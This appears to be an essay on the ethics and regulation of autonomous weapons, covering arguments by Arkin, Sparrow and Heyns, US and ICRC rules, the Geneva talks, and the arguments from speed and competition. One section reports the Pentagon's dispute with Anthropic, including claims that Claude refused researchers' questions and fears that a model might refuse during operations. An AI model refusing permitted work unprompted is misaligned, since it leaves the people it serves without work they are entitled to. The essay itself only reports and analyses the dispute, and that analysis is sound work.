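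Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has proposed an "ethical governor" to avoid some of these difficulties. As Asaro summarises it, the governor would translate the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's orders into constraints, and would block any action they forbid. A developer could make these constraints very cautious. For example, the weapon might hold its fire whenever it estimated more than a 1% chance of killing a civilian. It would then pass up many lawful attacks, but the law does not require anyone to make every attack it permits.

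A cautious governor is a good answer where the estimate can be trusted. However, software can report high confidence in a wrong answer, as the Air Force's missile-recognition program showed. The 1% limit is also a human judgement about proportionality, which someone made in advance without knowing the target. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns of a gradual decline in civilian protection if states "treat probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment".

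Asaro's own conclusion is much broader. He holds that the law was written for human agents, and that no level of performance would entitle a machine to take their place, just as no program should replace a judge. The comparison with a court is weak, because a defendant can question the rule and appeal, while an enemy soldier gets no hearing even when the gunner is human. Asaro wants an informed human decision "in each and every use of force", though he allows that a treaty might exempt borderline cases such as defences against ballistic missiles. The text of the law does not settle whether he is right, so he also needs a moral argument to rule out a machine that obeyed the law better than people do.

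### Sparrow and the search for someone to blame

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It is not a malfunction. The machine knows that they want to surrender and has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, asks whom to put on trial instead:

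1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. Designers cannot fairly answer for choices that a machine makes after learning from its own experience.
3. A commander cannot fairly answer for choices that he did not control.
4. A machine cannot answer for anything, because nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such machines in war.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He argues that killing enemies without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He also gives the practical reason that courts can't deter war crimes if there is nobody to prosecute.

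Sparrow argues for the fourth premise even though it may seem obvious. An army could switch off or damage a robot, but this wouldn't be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that people found morally compelling. If it could suffer like that, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and the army would lose its main reason for building it. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too young to bear the blame.

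The third premise is the most doubtful. A man who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even though he did not choose which child. A commander who releases a weapon he knows is unpredictable is reckless in the same way. Designers who hide a failed test are also to blame, and a state can owe compensation for what its forces do even if no court convicts anyone. Michael Horowitz oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons. In an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he says the duty to have a responsible human behind any use of force is the same for "a bow and arrow, a radar-guided missile, or an autonomous weapon system".

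Sparrow anticipated part of this reply. He accepts that a commander who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land off target, and that existing autonomous weapons are similar enough for the same rule to apply. But he finds it strange to treat a weapon's mistakes like stray shells when its makers sell it as capable of choosing targets well. He argues that as machines make more of the choices, it becomes less fair to punish the officer for them.

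That is true of criminal guilt, which usually depends on what a person knew or intended. If an officer had good reason to trust a thoroughly tested weapon and it did something unforeseeable, he is not a war criminal, and perhaps nobody is. But the same is true when a hidden flaw sends an ordinary missile into a house. Sparrow allows for such accidents and objects only to weapons that typically leave no one to blame. Nobody knows how common these cases would be. States could reduce their number by deciding before a weapon enters service who must answer for its failures. Under such a rule, it would be fair to relieve an officer of command if he knew the terms and was free not to use the weapon, but unfair to imprison him for a massacre he did not intend and could not have predicted.

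Some philosophers reject the first premise too. They argue that respect for enemies and civilians does not require someone to blame for each death, and that what matters is whether a weapon distributes the risks of war fairly. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* concludes that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle and that Sparrow's responsibility gap rests on a mistake.

Sparrow's recent comments show that his argument applies poorly to most weapons in use. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he was not sure that the drone used in the Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia counted as fully autonomous, because people had chosen both the kind of target and the petrol station. It is easy to find people to hold responsible for that attack. His argument would apply much better to an AI agent that planned its own operations.

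Keeping a person in charge does not guarantee accountability either. Sparrow noted in 2007 that a pilot may make the final decision and still depend on a computer's icons to tell friend from foe. People approved the attack on the school at Minab, and the public still does not know who was at fault.

### Dignity, shells and mines

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made the dignity argument prominent in 2013. Machines "lack morality and mortality", he wrote, and should not have the power of life and death over people (JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013)). Presumably mortality matters because a person who kills has some idea of what he is taking away. Put as premises, the argument is:

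1. Nobody should kill a person unless someone who can grasp the value of a life has considered whether to take it.
2. An autonomous weapon kills people whom nobody has considered in this way.
3. It therefore wrongs them, even if they were lawful targets whom a soldier would have killed anyway.

Heyns told the Human Rights Council that taking any life "deserves as a minimum some deliberation", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. Asaro similarly interprets the legal principle of distinction as requiring attackers to think about the people who may die, as well as to classify them correctly as civilians or combatants.

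One objection is that a shell doesn't understand the value of a life either. Defenders can answer that the gunner does, but he may be 20 kilometres away and know nothing about his victims except their map reference. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon against a column of tanks has thought about the tank crews at least as much as that gunner has thought about his victims. Some autonomous weapons meet the requirement if it is enough to consider people as a group, but most artillery fails it if someone must consider each person individually.

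Mines create a similar problem. In 2007 Sparrow accepted that anti-personnel mines were wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies, which is consistent with his view of robots. But some modern anti-tank mines can distinguish a tank from a tractor and explode only when a whole column is inside the minefield. Sparrow told Jacobin that it was "hard to get too worried about that", though a mine that destroys a tank kills a crew whom nobody has considered individually. The difference may be that a tank in a war is a military target whoever is inside, while a person on foot could be a fighter, a prisoner or a farmer. That is a good reason to treat weapons aimed at people more strictly, but it comes from the duty of distinction, not from dignity.

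Sparrow later conceded in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the dignity argument has weaker foundations than critics of these weapons sometimes claim. Its strongest form depends on seeing the robot as the killer. If the robot is only the means by which people kill, whether its use is disrespectful depends on convention. Conventions can still be important. For example, armies punish soldiers who mutilate corpses, though the dead feel nothing. Sparrow thinks this weaker foundation is enough to justify a ban. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) replies that the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is an illusion, so it cannot support a moral distinction.

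The responsibility and dignity arguments both depend on whether the weapon is a tool or is itself the killer. If it is a tool, its users are responsible for the deaths, and killing with it is as respectful or disrespectful as killing with their other tools. If it is the killer, there may be nobody to blame, and the victim has been killed by something that cannot value a life. Today's attack drones are much closer to tools.

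Another version of the argument concerns motives. According to *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that moral reasoning can't be written down as rules and that a machine can't act for the right reasons. But soldiers often act for the wrong reasons. A soldier who kills a lawful target out of hatred knows he is taking a life and may enjoy it, and it is hard to believe that his victim dies with more dignity than someone killed by a machine.

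Many people still share the moral intuition behind the dignity argument. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called killing by machines without human control "morally repugnant" in July 2026 (Common Dreams' *AI 'Must Be Governed,' Says UN Chief, Sounding Alarm Over Killer Robots*). States have banned weapons on similar grounds before, and they don't need a complete philosophical theory to do it. But the argument offers little to persuade someone who lacks the intuition.

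### Mercy, refusal and revenge

Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, often thinks about the problem in terms of Egypt in 2011. In a column that Formosa Deportiva republished, he recalls the mass protests in Tahrir Square against President Hosni Mubarak. Mubarak's fate was sealed when the army made clear that it would refuse to fire on the protesters. Killer robots would have had no such qualms, Roth argues, and with them Mubarak might have stayed in power. The restraint argument can be set out like this:

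1. Soldiers sometimes spare people they could kill, and sometimes refuse unlawful orders.
2. Rulers and commanders know this, and it limits what they order.
3. A weapon refuses nothing unless the people who control it want it to.
4. Replacing soldiers with such weapons therefore removes a protection for the people they would be ordered to kill.

Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, also warned that states could use these weapons to suppress demonstrations and domestic enemies. Some of the best support for this warning comes from Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College and want the United States to lead in building such weapons. In *Beyond Belief* (2024), they argue that totalitarian governments will be drawn to autonomous forces because their own soldiers may one day turn against them. Hill and Gerras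 present this as a reason to expect competition, but it also supports Roth's third and fourth premises.

Egypt also shows the limits of the argument. An army's leaders may hold back because they expect the ruler to fall, not out of mercy. In August 2013, after the army had removed Mubarak's elected successor, Egyptian security forces killed hundreds of protesters around Cairo's Rabaa al-Adawiya square. Protesters therefore can't count on soldiers to refuse orders. But a ruler who relies on soldiers needs thousands of people to cooperate and can't be sure they will, whereas a small loyal staff could run a force of machines.

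The main objection is that people also bring cruelty, fear and revenge to war. Roth himself quotes an Israeli soldier who trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The soldier said that everyone there had lost people on 7 October 2023, and that "the machine did it coldly". The objection is serious because a grieving soldier may kill people who pose no threat, while a machine that selects targets by fixed criteria will not add names out of grief.

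Roth replies that people choose the criteria. Programmers and commanders decide how much evidence is enough and how many errors to tolerate, and they may have been as angry as the soldier. A permissive threshold would then apply that anger to everyone the system scores. The soldier also said that the machine's coldness "made it easier". *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as their targets. Official approval and routine already make killing easier, and on this account the technology strengthens both effects and so erodes moral restraint. Evidence about how operators behave would be needed to show how large this effect is and whether it outweighs the removal of soldiers' rage.

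Developers could also program restraint into a weapon, such as a rule against firing on an unarmed crowd. This would help a government that wanted to obey the law and feared that some of its soldiers would not. But a government that wanted to fire on a crowd would remove the rule, and the people in the crowd would have no way to know. The restraint argument is therefore more persuasive about repression than about fighting between armies, where disciplined troops receive few orders they would think of refusing.

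### Machines that might fight more lawfully

Arkin sees a robot's lack of fear as an advantage. A soldier at a checkpoint sees a car approaching fast and can't tell whether it carries a bomb or a family in a hurry. He may die if he waits to find out, whereas a robot can wait because the army would lose only a machine. Asaro reports Arkin's claim that such machines could be sacrificed where nobody would expect a person to give up his life, and might therefore follow the law better than people do. Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the ICRC, said in 2011 that a programmed robot could behave "more ethically and far more cautiously" than a human being, but he also asked what would happen if it proved impossible to program one reliably.

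Asaro answers that a robot under remote control would also allow its operator to wait, because the operator isn't in the car's path. He adds that software that was better than people at telling civilians from fighters could advise a soldier without having the power to fire. Both answers are good at the checkpoint but weaker near the front in Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its operator. The choice there may be between an autonomous drone, a less precise weapon and no attack at all.

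Horowitz told Schneider that about 40 armed forces have used autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, mostly with simple, predictable software. A missile that homes in on radar gets no human supervision after launch, and the radar it finds could be on the roof of a school. Even so, he considers guided missiles far better than the area bombing of the Second World War, which needed dozens of aircraft and an enormous weight of bombs to hit one site. A rule that treated all autonomy as suspect could push armies back towards cruder methods. Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the arms company Anduril, described the choice as one "between smart weapons and dumb weapons" in an interview quoted by Common Dreams.

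The history supports Horowitz on accuracy. Guidance reduces the harm from missing a target, but not the harm from choosing the wrong one. The Tomahawks that hit the school at Minab were precise weapons. Asaro argues that precision only makes more ethical conduct possible, and gives the user a greater duty to choose targets carefully. Luckey also leaves out the option of a smart weapon whose target a person has chosen.

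Horowitz adds that nobody cares more than the armed forces about whether weapons work, because their lives depend on it. This is a good reason to expect them to reject weapons that miss or attack their own side, but a weaker reason to expect them to reject weapons that hit too many enemy civilians, since those mistakes don't endanger the people who fire.

Hill and Gerras go furthest, discussing "empowered military AI" that makes lethal decisions independently. They accuse its critics of confusing "we should not do it" with "we cannot do it". People tire, forget and lose their tempers, and biology limits their intelligence. Hill and Gerras see no similar limit on machines. They think moral objections have rarely stopped the development of terrible weapons, and that governments control weapons better once both sides have them. They also expect human approval to become a bottleneck in fast operations.

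They want armies to accept that machines are superior only after repeated, fair tests against human experts in complex and uncertain battle scenarios, where an AI must prove "better than the best". They would accept that the sceptics were right if machines kept failing after decades of work and perhaps trillions of dollars. This standard is much more demanding than a few successful demonstrations, and it is also a response to people who simply assume that human judgement is superior.

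The proposal has a gap on proportionality, where the law is vaguest. Testers can stage 1,000 surrenders and count how many a machine recognises, because they know who was surrendering. They can't score proportionality decisions this way, because experienced officers may disagree about whether five deaths were excessive. A test could show only how often the machine agreed with them. Hill and Gerras also "feel confident" that machines face no inherent limits, but this is a prediction, not a test result. Their War College colleagues Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf drew a different lesson from numerous war games. In War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, they hold that AI is very good at processing data and speeding up work but cannot master the art of command, which needs ethical judgement and empathy from leaders.

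Neither side has much direct evidence, since no published trial appears to have compared how soldiers and an autonomous weapon respond to the same surrendering enemies or the same crowded street. Arkin's claim could be right, but nobody has shown that yet.

### If machines outperformed people

Suppose that in such a trial soldiers wrongly fired on 40 of 1,000 surrendering enemies and a machine wrongly fired on ten, and that the machine did as well in battle as in the trial.

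The legal argument would then fail on distinction, because its third premise would be false for surrender. An army that insisted on human judgement would kill 30 more people whom the law protects. The argument would partly hold for proportionality, because there would still be no agreed way to show that the machine's judgements were better.

The responsibility argument would remain but count for less. There might be no one to blame for the ten deaths, while a court could in principle try someone for many of the 40. Justice for the dead is important, but most people would rather live than have someone to blame for their death. States could also deal with much of this problem by establishing in advance that commanders, designers and governments are answerable.

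The dignity argument does not depend on the number of mistakes, so better machines would not weaken it. Its supporters would, however, have to say why avoiding this wrong was worth 30 lives. They might avoid that choice by adopting Asaro's proposal to use the machine as an adviser. If a soldier could fire only when he and the machine both judged that the enemy was not surrendering, and their mistakes were independent, they would wrongly fire on 0.04 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.4 people on average. As with two human reviewers, shared mistakes would make the real figure higher. The pair could still make fewer wrongful attacks than either alone, though they would also forgo some lawful ones. A superior machine is therefore a reason to give it a veto, but not necessarily to remove the person. This does not help when there is no time for two judgements, as when a missile is seconds from a ship, but in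 such cases the target is usually an object and the dignity argument hardly applies.

If machines killed fewer people who had surrendered than soldiers did, soldiers' mercy would no longer be a reason to prefer soldiers in battle. But the other part of the restraint argument, that soldiers can refuse orders, would matter more. A more capable and more obedient weapon would be more useful to a ruler who wanted to turn it on his own people, however well it did in tests of recognising surrender.

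## Rules that require human control, and the objections of speed and competition

A government that accepts any of these arguments still has to turn it into a rule that engineers and officers can follow. The general law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with them. Existing and proposed rules describe the human role in different words, and the wording affects which weapons an army may use.

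### Judgement, control and prohibition

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive doesn't require a person in the loop. It doesn't define "appropriate", so the level may be high for a strike in a city and low for a gun that defends a ship, and an officer can exercise judgement once, when deciding to launch, without considering each target.

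The phrase about human judgement has not changed since the first version in 2012. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, calls it a centrepiece of the US position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clarify the phrase.

The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time, an area and other limits that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must do so again before it enters service. Some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects, not people, are exempt from these reviews, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive them in urgent cases.

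Campaigners and many states prefer "meaningful human control". Under this standard, people must understand a weapon, foresee what it will do in the circumstances and be able to limit its use of force. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to ban autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. "Control" demands more than "judgment", because an officer can use good judgement in launching a weapon but be unable to predict or restrain it afterwards. "Meaningful" is meant to exclude approval by someone who lacks the time or information to disagree. But it is no more precise than "appropriate", and two governments could sign a treaty containing it and still disagree about how it applies to most weapons.

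The ICRC relies less on a general phrase about human control than on specific rules. It proposes banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those aimed at people, and limiting all others. Its first joint appeal with the UN proposed limits on where, when and for how long armies use such weapons, on the types of target and on the scale of force (UN News, 2023). The ban on targeting people is the easiest of these rules to apply, since engineers know whether they have trained a weapon to look for people. The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply, because testing cannot show that a weapon is predictable in every condition.

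### A drone that loses its link

Suppose an army launches an attack drone towards a road behind enemy lines, and jamming cuts the radio link before the drone arrives. Its camera picks up a tank, an army lorry and a civilian lorry. The software must choose one of them to attack or turn the drone away.

The US directive classifies the drone by what its operator did earlier. If he marked the tank on his screen, the drone is semi-autonomous, because it only follows a target that a person selected. It is still semi-autonomous if he selected a particular enemy column and the drone picks a vehicle within it. But if he told it to attack any tank it found, he selected only a class of target, and the drone is autonomous. It would then need the senior reviews, because it is not defending anything.

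The first version of the directive (Department of Defense, 2012) explicitly required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle would not select new targets by itself if it lost communications. The 2023 version omits this rule. The practical effect may be small, because a drone built to select new targets would count as autonomous and need senior approval anyway.

An approved autonomous drone doesn't have to stop just because it has lost its link. It may continue if the commander intended it to hunt tanks within five kilometres for ten minutes without a link, but it must turn away if he intended the operator to confirm each target.

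Supporters of meaningful human control would ask whether the operator could foresee which vehicles would be on the road, and whether he knew how often the software confuses lorries with tanks. They might allow the drone's search on a closed military road but would reject it near a market. Others, like Asaro, want a human to decide on every attack and would forbid the search in both places.

The ICRC's ban on targeting people would not cover a search for tanks, although an attack would kill the crew. Its ban on unpredictable weapons might cover it, depending on the road and the software. In its 2021 position, the ICRC also suggested limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by their nature. That would allow attacks on the tank but probably not on a lorry of a type civilians also drive.

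| After losing the link, the drone | US directive | Meaningful human control | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a tank that the operator marked | No senior review | Usually satisfied | Outside the bans |
| Picks a vehicle in a column that the operator selected | No senior review | Depends on what else is nearby | Allowed if predictable, within limits |
| Searches an area for any tank | Senior review | Depends on the area, the time and how strictly one reads the phrase | Allowed if predictable, within limits |
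| Searches an area for people | Senior review | Stop Killer Robots would ban it | Banned |

The sharpest disagreement is over drones that search for people, which the Pentagon is allowed to use if its officials approve them. Governments and lawyers also disagree about definitions. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and wants the Pentagon to update its definitions without starting again.

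Software that only proposes targets is largely outside these rules. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, which probably leaves out Maven, and the international talks concern weapons that select and attack targets themselves. Planners used Maven in the strike on the school at Minab, but people ordered the attack, so a treaty banning every autonomous weapon would not have prevented it.

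### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In their joint appeal of August 2026, António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric urged states to use the convention's review conference in November to begin negotiating a binding treaty. They wrote that states had made significant progress towards a shared understanding of the human judgement and control required.

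Their optimism had some basis. Before the conference, the convention's group of governmental experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument, though not on whether it should be binding. An earlier draft, from 2025, had called for human judgement and control appropriate to the context. That wording combines the American "judgment" with the campaigners' "control", and how much of each it requires depends on the context. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

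The conference met from 16 to 20 November and ended in the early hours of the 21st, after talks through the night. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. According to the Guardian, as relayed in LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), Russia obstructed tougher limits by dragging out the talks. LB.ua also lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, even though its army depends heavily on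 drones.

The parties gave the experts two more years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk".

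Nakamitsu is right that a treaty is still possible, but the states that blocked it in November can block it again in 2028. Supporters could negotiate a separate treaty elsewhere, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia, China and Israel joined neither of those treaties. Such a treaty could still discourage trade in the weapons and make their use more embarrassing, but it would not directly bind the armies that worry its supporters most.

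### A revision of US policy

While the talks continued, the US government prepared to rely more on machines. On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* suggests that this could radically change the American approach. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text appears to be public. The memorandum also orders the Pentagon to adopt AI that respects the chain of command, according to the Associated Press report *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). A machine that chose its own targets on a commander's orders would still meet that requirement.

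The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried the article as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move humans from being in the loop to supervising. The chapter also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems, but that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Directive 3000.09 has never required this, and the promise would be more reassuring if the Pentagon wrote it into the revised doctrine.

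### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic tried to limit the military use of Claude by contract. It had signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. No law specifically bans autonomous weapons, so a limit to lawful purposes would permit many of them.

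The talks failed, and on 3 March Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let him exclude its products from Pentagon contracts. US forces were reportedly using Claude at the time in the war with Iran, which had begun three days earlier.

The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on software that might refuse requests. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon cited an agency where Claude would not answer researchers' questions, and a possible operation that Anthropic had called a breach of its terms of use. Officials feared that people would die if the model refused during an operation. A democratic argument also supports the Pentagon's position, since voters can remove a president but not the managers of a software company.

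Anthropic argued that the designation was arbitrary, exceeded the Pentagon's powers and violated the constitution. It denied being a risk and argued that the Pentagon had a milder option. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy elsewhere, but this designation also affected Anthropic's business with other Pentagon contractors.

Two courts reached different results on the two designations. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that in August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" and permanently blocked it. The law in that case concerns the risk that an adversary will compromise a system. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain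 Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, so the majority did not require hostile intent. The majority also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). By 13 November Anthropic had challenged the ruling, but the designation remained in force, and contractors that relied on Claude risked breaching their contracts.

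It is reasonable to fear that a model might refuse mid-operation. That fear is a better argument against using an unpredictable model in combat than against a written limit, because if a limit is agreed beforehand, planners know not to build Claude into such a weapon. The California court decided whether the government had punished Anthropic unlawfully, and the appeals court decided how widely a procurement law applies, but neither decided whether a language model is fit to control a weapon.

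Contract terms are a weak substitute for public rules, since another supplier may accept what Anthropic refused. NSPM-11 weakens them further. It requires contract clauses ensuring that no company can prevent the use of an AI system, and it directs agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with that policy.

### The argument from speed

The objection to requiring approval for each attack can be set out like this:

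1. Some threats arrive, and some radio links fail, before a person can examine a target and approve the shot.
2. In those cases, a weapon that has to wait for approval will not fire.
3. The failure to fire will cost lives or lose battles.
4. A rule should therefore not require approval for each shot in those cases.

The speed objection is strongest in missile defence. Suppose a ship's radar first detects low-flying missiles at 25 kilometres. At 300 metres a second they arrive in about 83 seconds, and at 900 metres a second in about 28. If eight come together and an officer needs ten seconds to check each one, he needs 80 seconds. He would finish checking the slow missiles about three seconds before they hit, but could check only two of the fast ones, and the ship also needs time to shoot them down.

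All three premises hold in this case, and the rules mostly allow for it. Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised defences against "time-critical or saturation attacks" from its senior reviews, as long as they fire at objects. The ICRC's proposal would also allow a predictable gun that fires only at missiles.

A jammed drone is a harder case because it has lost contact with its operator. Turning back usually means a missed target and perhaps a lost drone, which is less serious than a sunken ship, but these losses add up over a campaign. If jamming cuts the link to six drones in ten before anyone has chosen a target, and those six must turn back, the army has to launch 2.5 times as many drones to carry out the same number of attacks. For an army with fewer soldiers and shells than its enemy, that could decide a battle. Operators can reduce the losses by choosing a target before the drone reaches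 the jamming, or by controlling it through a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. But cables limit the drone's range, and choosing early doesn't help if the enemy has moved.

The argument from speed does not work for most buildings, because they will still be there in an hour. A command post in a block of flats may be an urgent target if it is directing an attack. At Minab the hurry came from the US government, which could have given its planners more time. Commanders who cite speed should therefore have to show that the enemy's actions, not their own timetable, made it necessary.

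### The argument from competition

In a 2022 policy, Britain promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in selecting and attacking targets. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported in 2026 that some officials wanted to make that involvement optional because of rapid advances in drone warfare. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop, but Britain must be able to remove the human "when required". According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Βρετανία* (2026), he reasoned that adversaries would not operate under the same constraints. He denied any conflict with existing policy and noted that some British missiles can already find and strike targets with limited human intervention.

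Carns has a point about the policy. If human involvement need only be appropriate to the context, a minister can decide that in some contexts none is appropriate. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, warned that the change could put considerable pressure on the legal framework for military operations. That government has since been replaced, but Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in October, in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, that its successor had "doubled down" on military AI. Overton (2026) adds in *Autonomous military targeting* that the Ministry of Defence fails to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry would have trouble telling whether removing the human had increased that harm.

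The reasoning behind the officials' position is roughly this:

1. Adversaries will use weapons that do not wait for human approval.
2. Such weapons will beat weapons that do wait.
3. No agreement will reliably stop adversaries from using them.
4. A state that keeps the requirement will therefore lose to one that drops it.

The prediction about adversaries is well supported, since Russia has already sent drones without operator links against Zaporizhzhia. It is less certain that such weapons will win. A faster weapon helps only if it attacks the right targets, and by one manufacturer's account, camouflage still defeated more than half of automatic targeting attempts in Ukraine. An army may also gain little from faster attacks if it is short of munitions or good intelligence.

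The most serious part of the objection is the doubt that agreements would hold. A few lines of software can determine whether a drone waits for human approval, and an army could change them after inspectors have left. Fear of an enemy can also lead states to withdraw from treaties. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. They now thought the restriction was too dangerous to keep, though they still believed that mines kill civilians.

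Even if all three premises are true, they justify less than some officials want. They support building a weapon that can operate without a communications link, and perhaps using it against an invading army. They don't show that it should search a town or attack people, because a state still has duties to civilians even when its enemy disregards them.

### Limits set before launch

The best reply to both arguments is to have a human make the decision before launch. An officer who can't approve the final shot can still decide what the drone may search for, where, and for how long. These limits need no radio link and take no time during the attack.

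Their effect can be large. Suppose the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 100 for a tank, and each mistake is independent. If the drone passes n civilian vehicles, the chance that it mistakes at least one for a target is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

A drone that searches 20 square kilometres of farmland, with one civilian vehicle in every two square kilometres, passes ten of them and has a 9.6% chance of mistaking at least one for its target. If the officer limits the search to two square kilometres, the drone passes one vehicle and the chance falls to 1%. He could get a similar result over the larger area by choosing a road that civilians have already left. Limiting the type of target changes the error rate itself, because software that looks only for tanks should confuse fewer civilian vehicles with its target than software that looks for lorries.

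The calculation depends on an error rate that may not hold in new conditions. Even if the rate is worse than expected, a short search in an empty area is still safer because the drone has fewer chances to make a mistake. Limits on area and time are therefore more dependable than a promise of better recognition.

The US directive is weak because it requires limits but does not set any. A commander could intend his drones to search 100 kilometres of road for eight hours, and they would comply with the directive as long as they stayed within those bounds. A stricter rule could set maximum times for particular kinds of weapon, or forbid searches in towns. States would argue over the numbers, but an investigator could check a drone's flight record against them, which he could not do with the directive's word "appropriate".

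### Accidental war and nuclear weapons

The competition argument treats a faster weapon as an advantage for whoever has it. But each side's automation also increases the risk that a false alarm or misread signal will start a war, and both sides would suffer from that. Let a be the military edge that one side gains, at the other's expense, by removing human approval. Let p be the yearly chance of accidental war that each side adds by doing so, and C the cost of that war to each of them. Whatever the rival does, a side that removes approval changes its own position by:

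a − pC

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the edge is worth 10, that each side that removes human approval adds 1% a year to the risk of war, and that a war would mean a loss of 600 for each side. Removing approval then gains a side 10 − 6 = 4, so both do it. But their edges then cancel out, and the added risk leaves each with an expected loss of 12, so both would have been better off keeping approval. If each removal added 2% instead, removing approval would bring a net loss of 2 (10 − 12 = −2), and a careful government would keep it even if its rival did not.

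Governments therefore have a reason to agree on limits even if they distrust each other, provided they take the risk seriously and can see whether the other side complies. They can't easily inspect each other's software, but they can observe how each other's forces behave. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they met at sea, and each navy could see when the other broke the rules.

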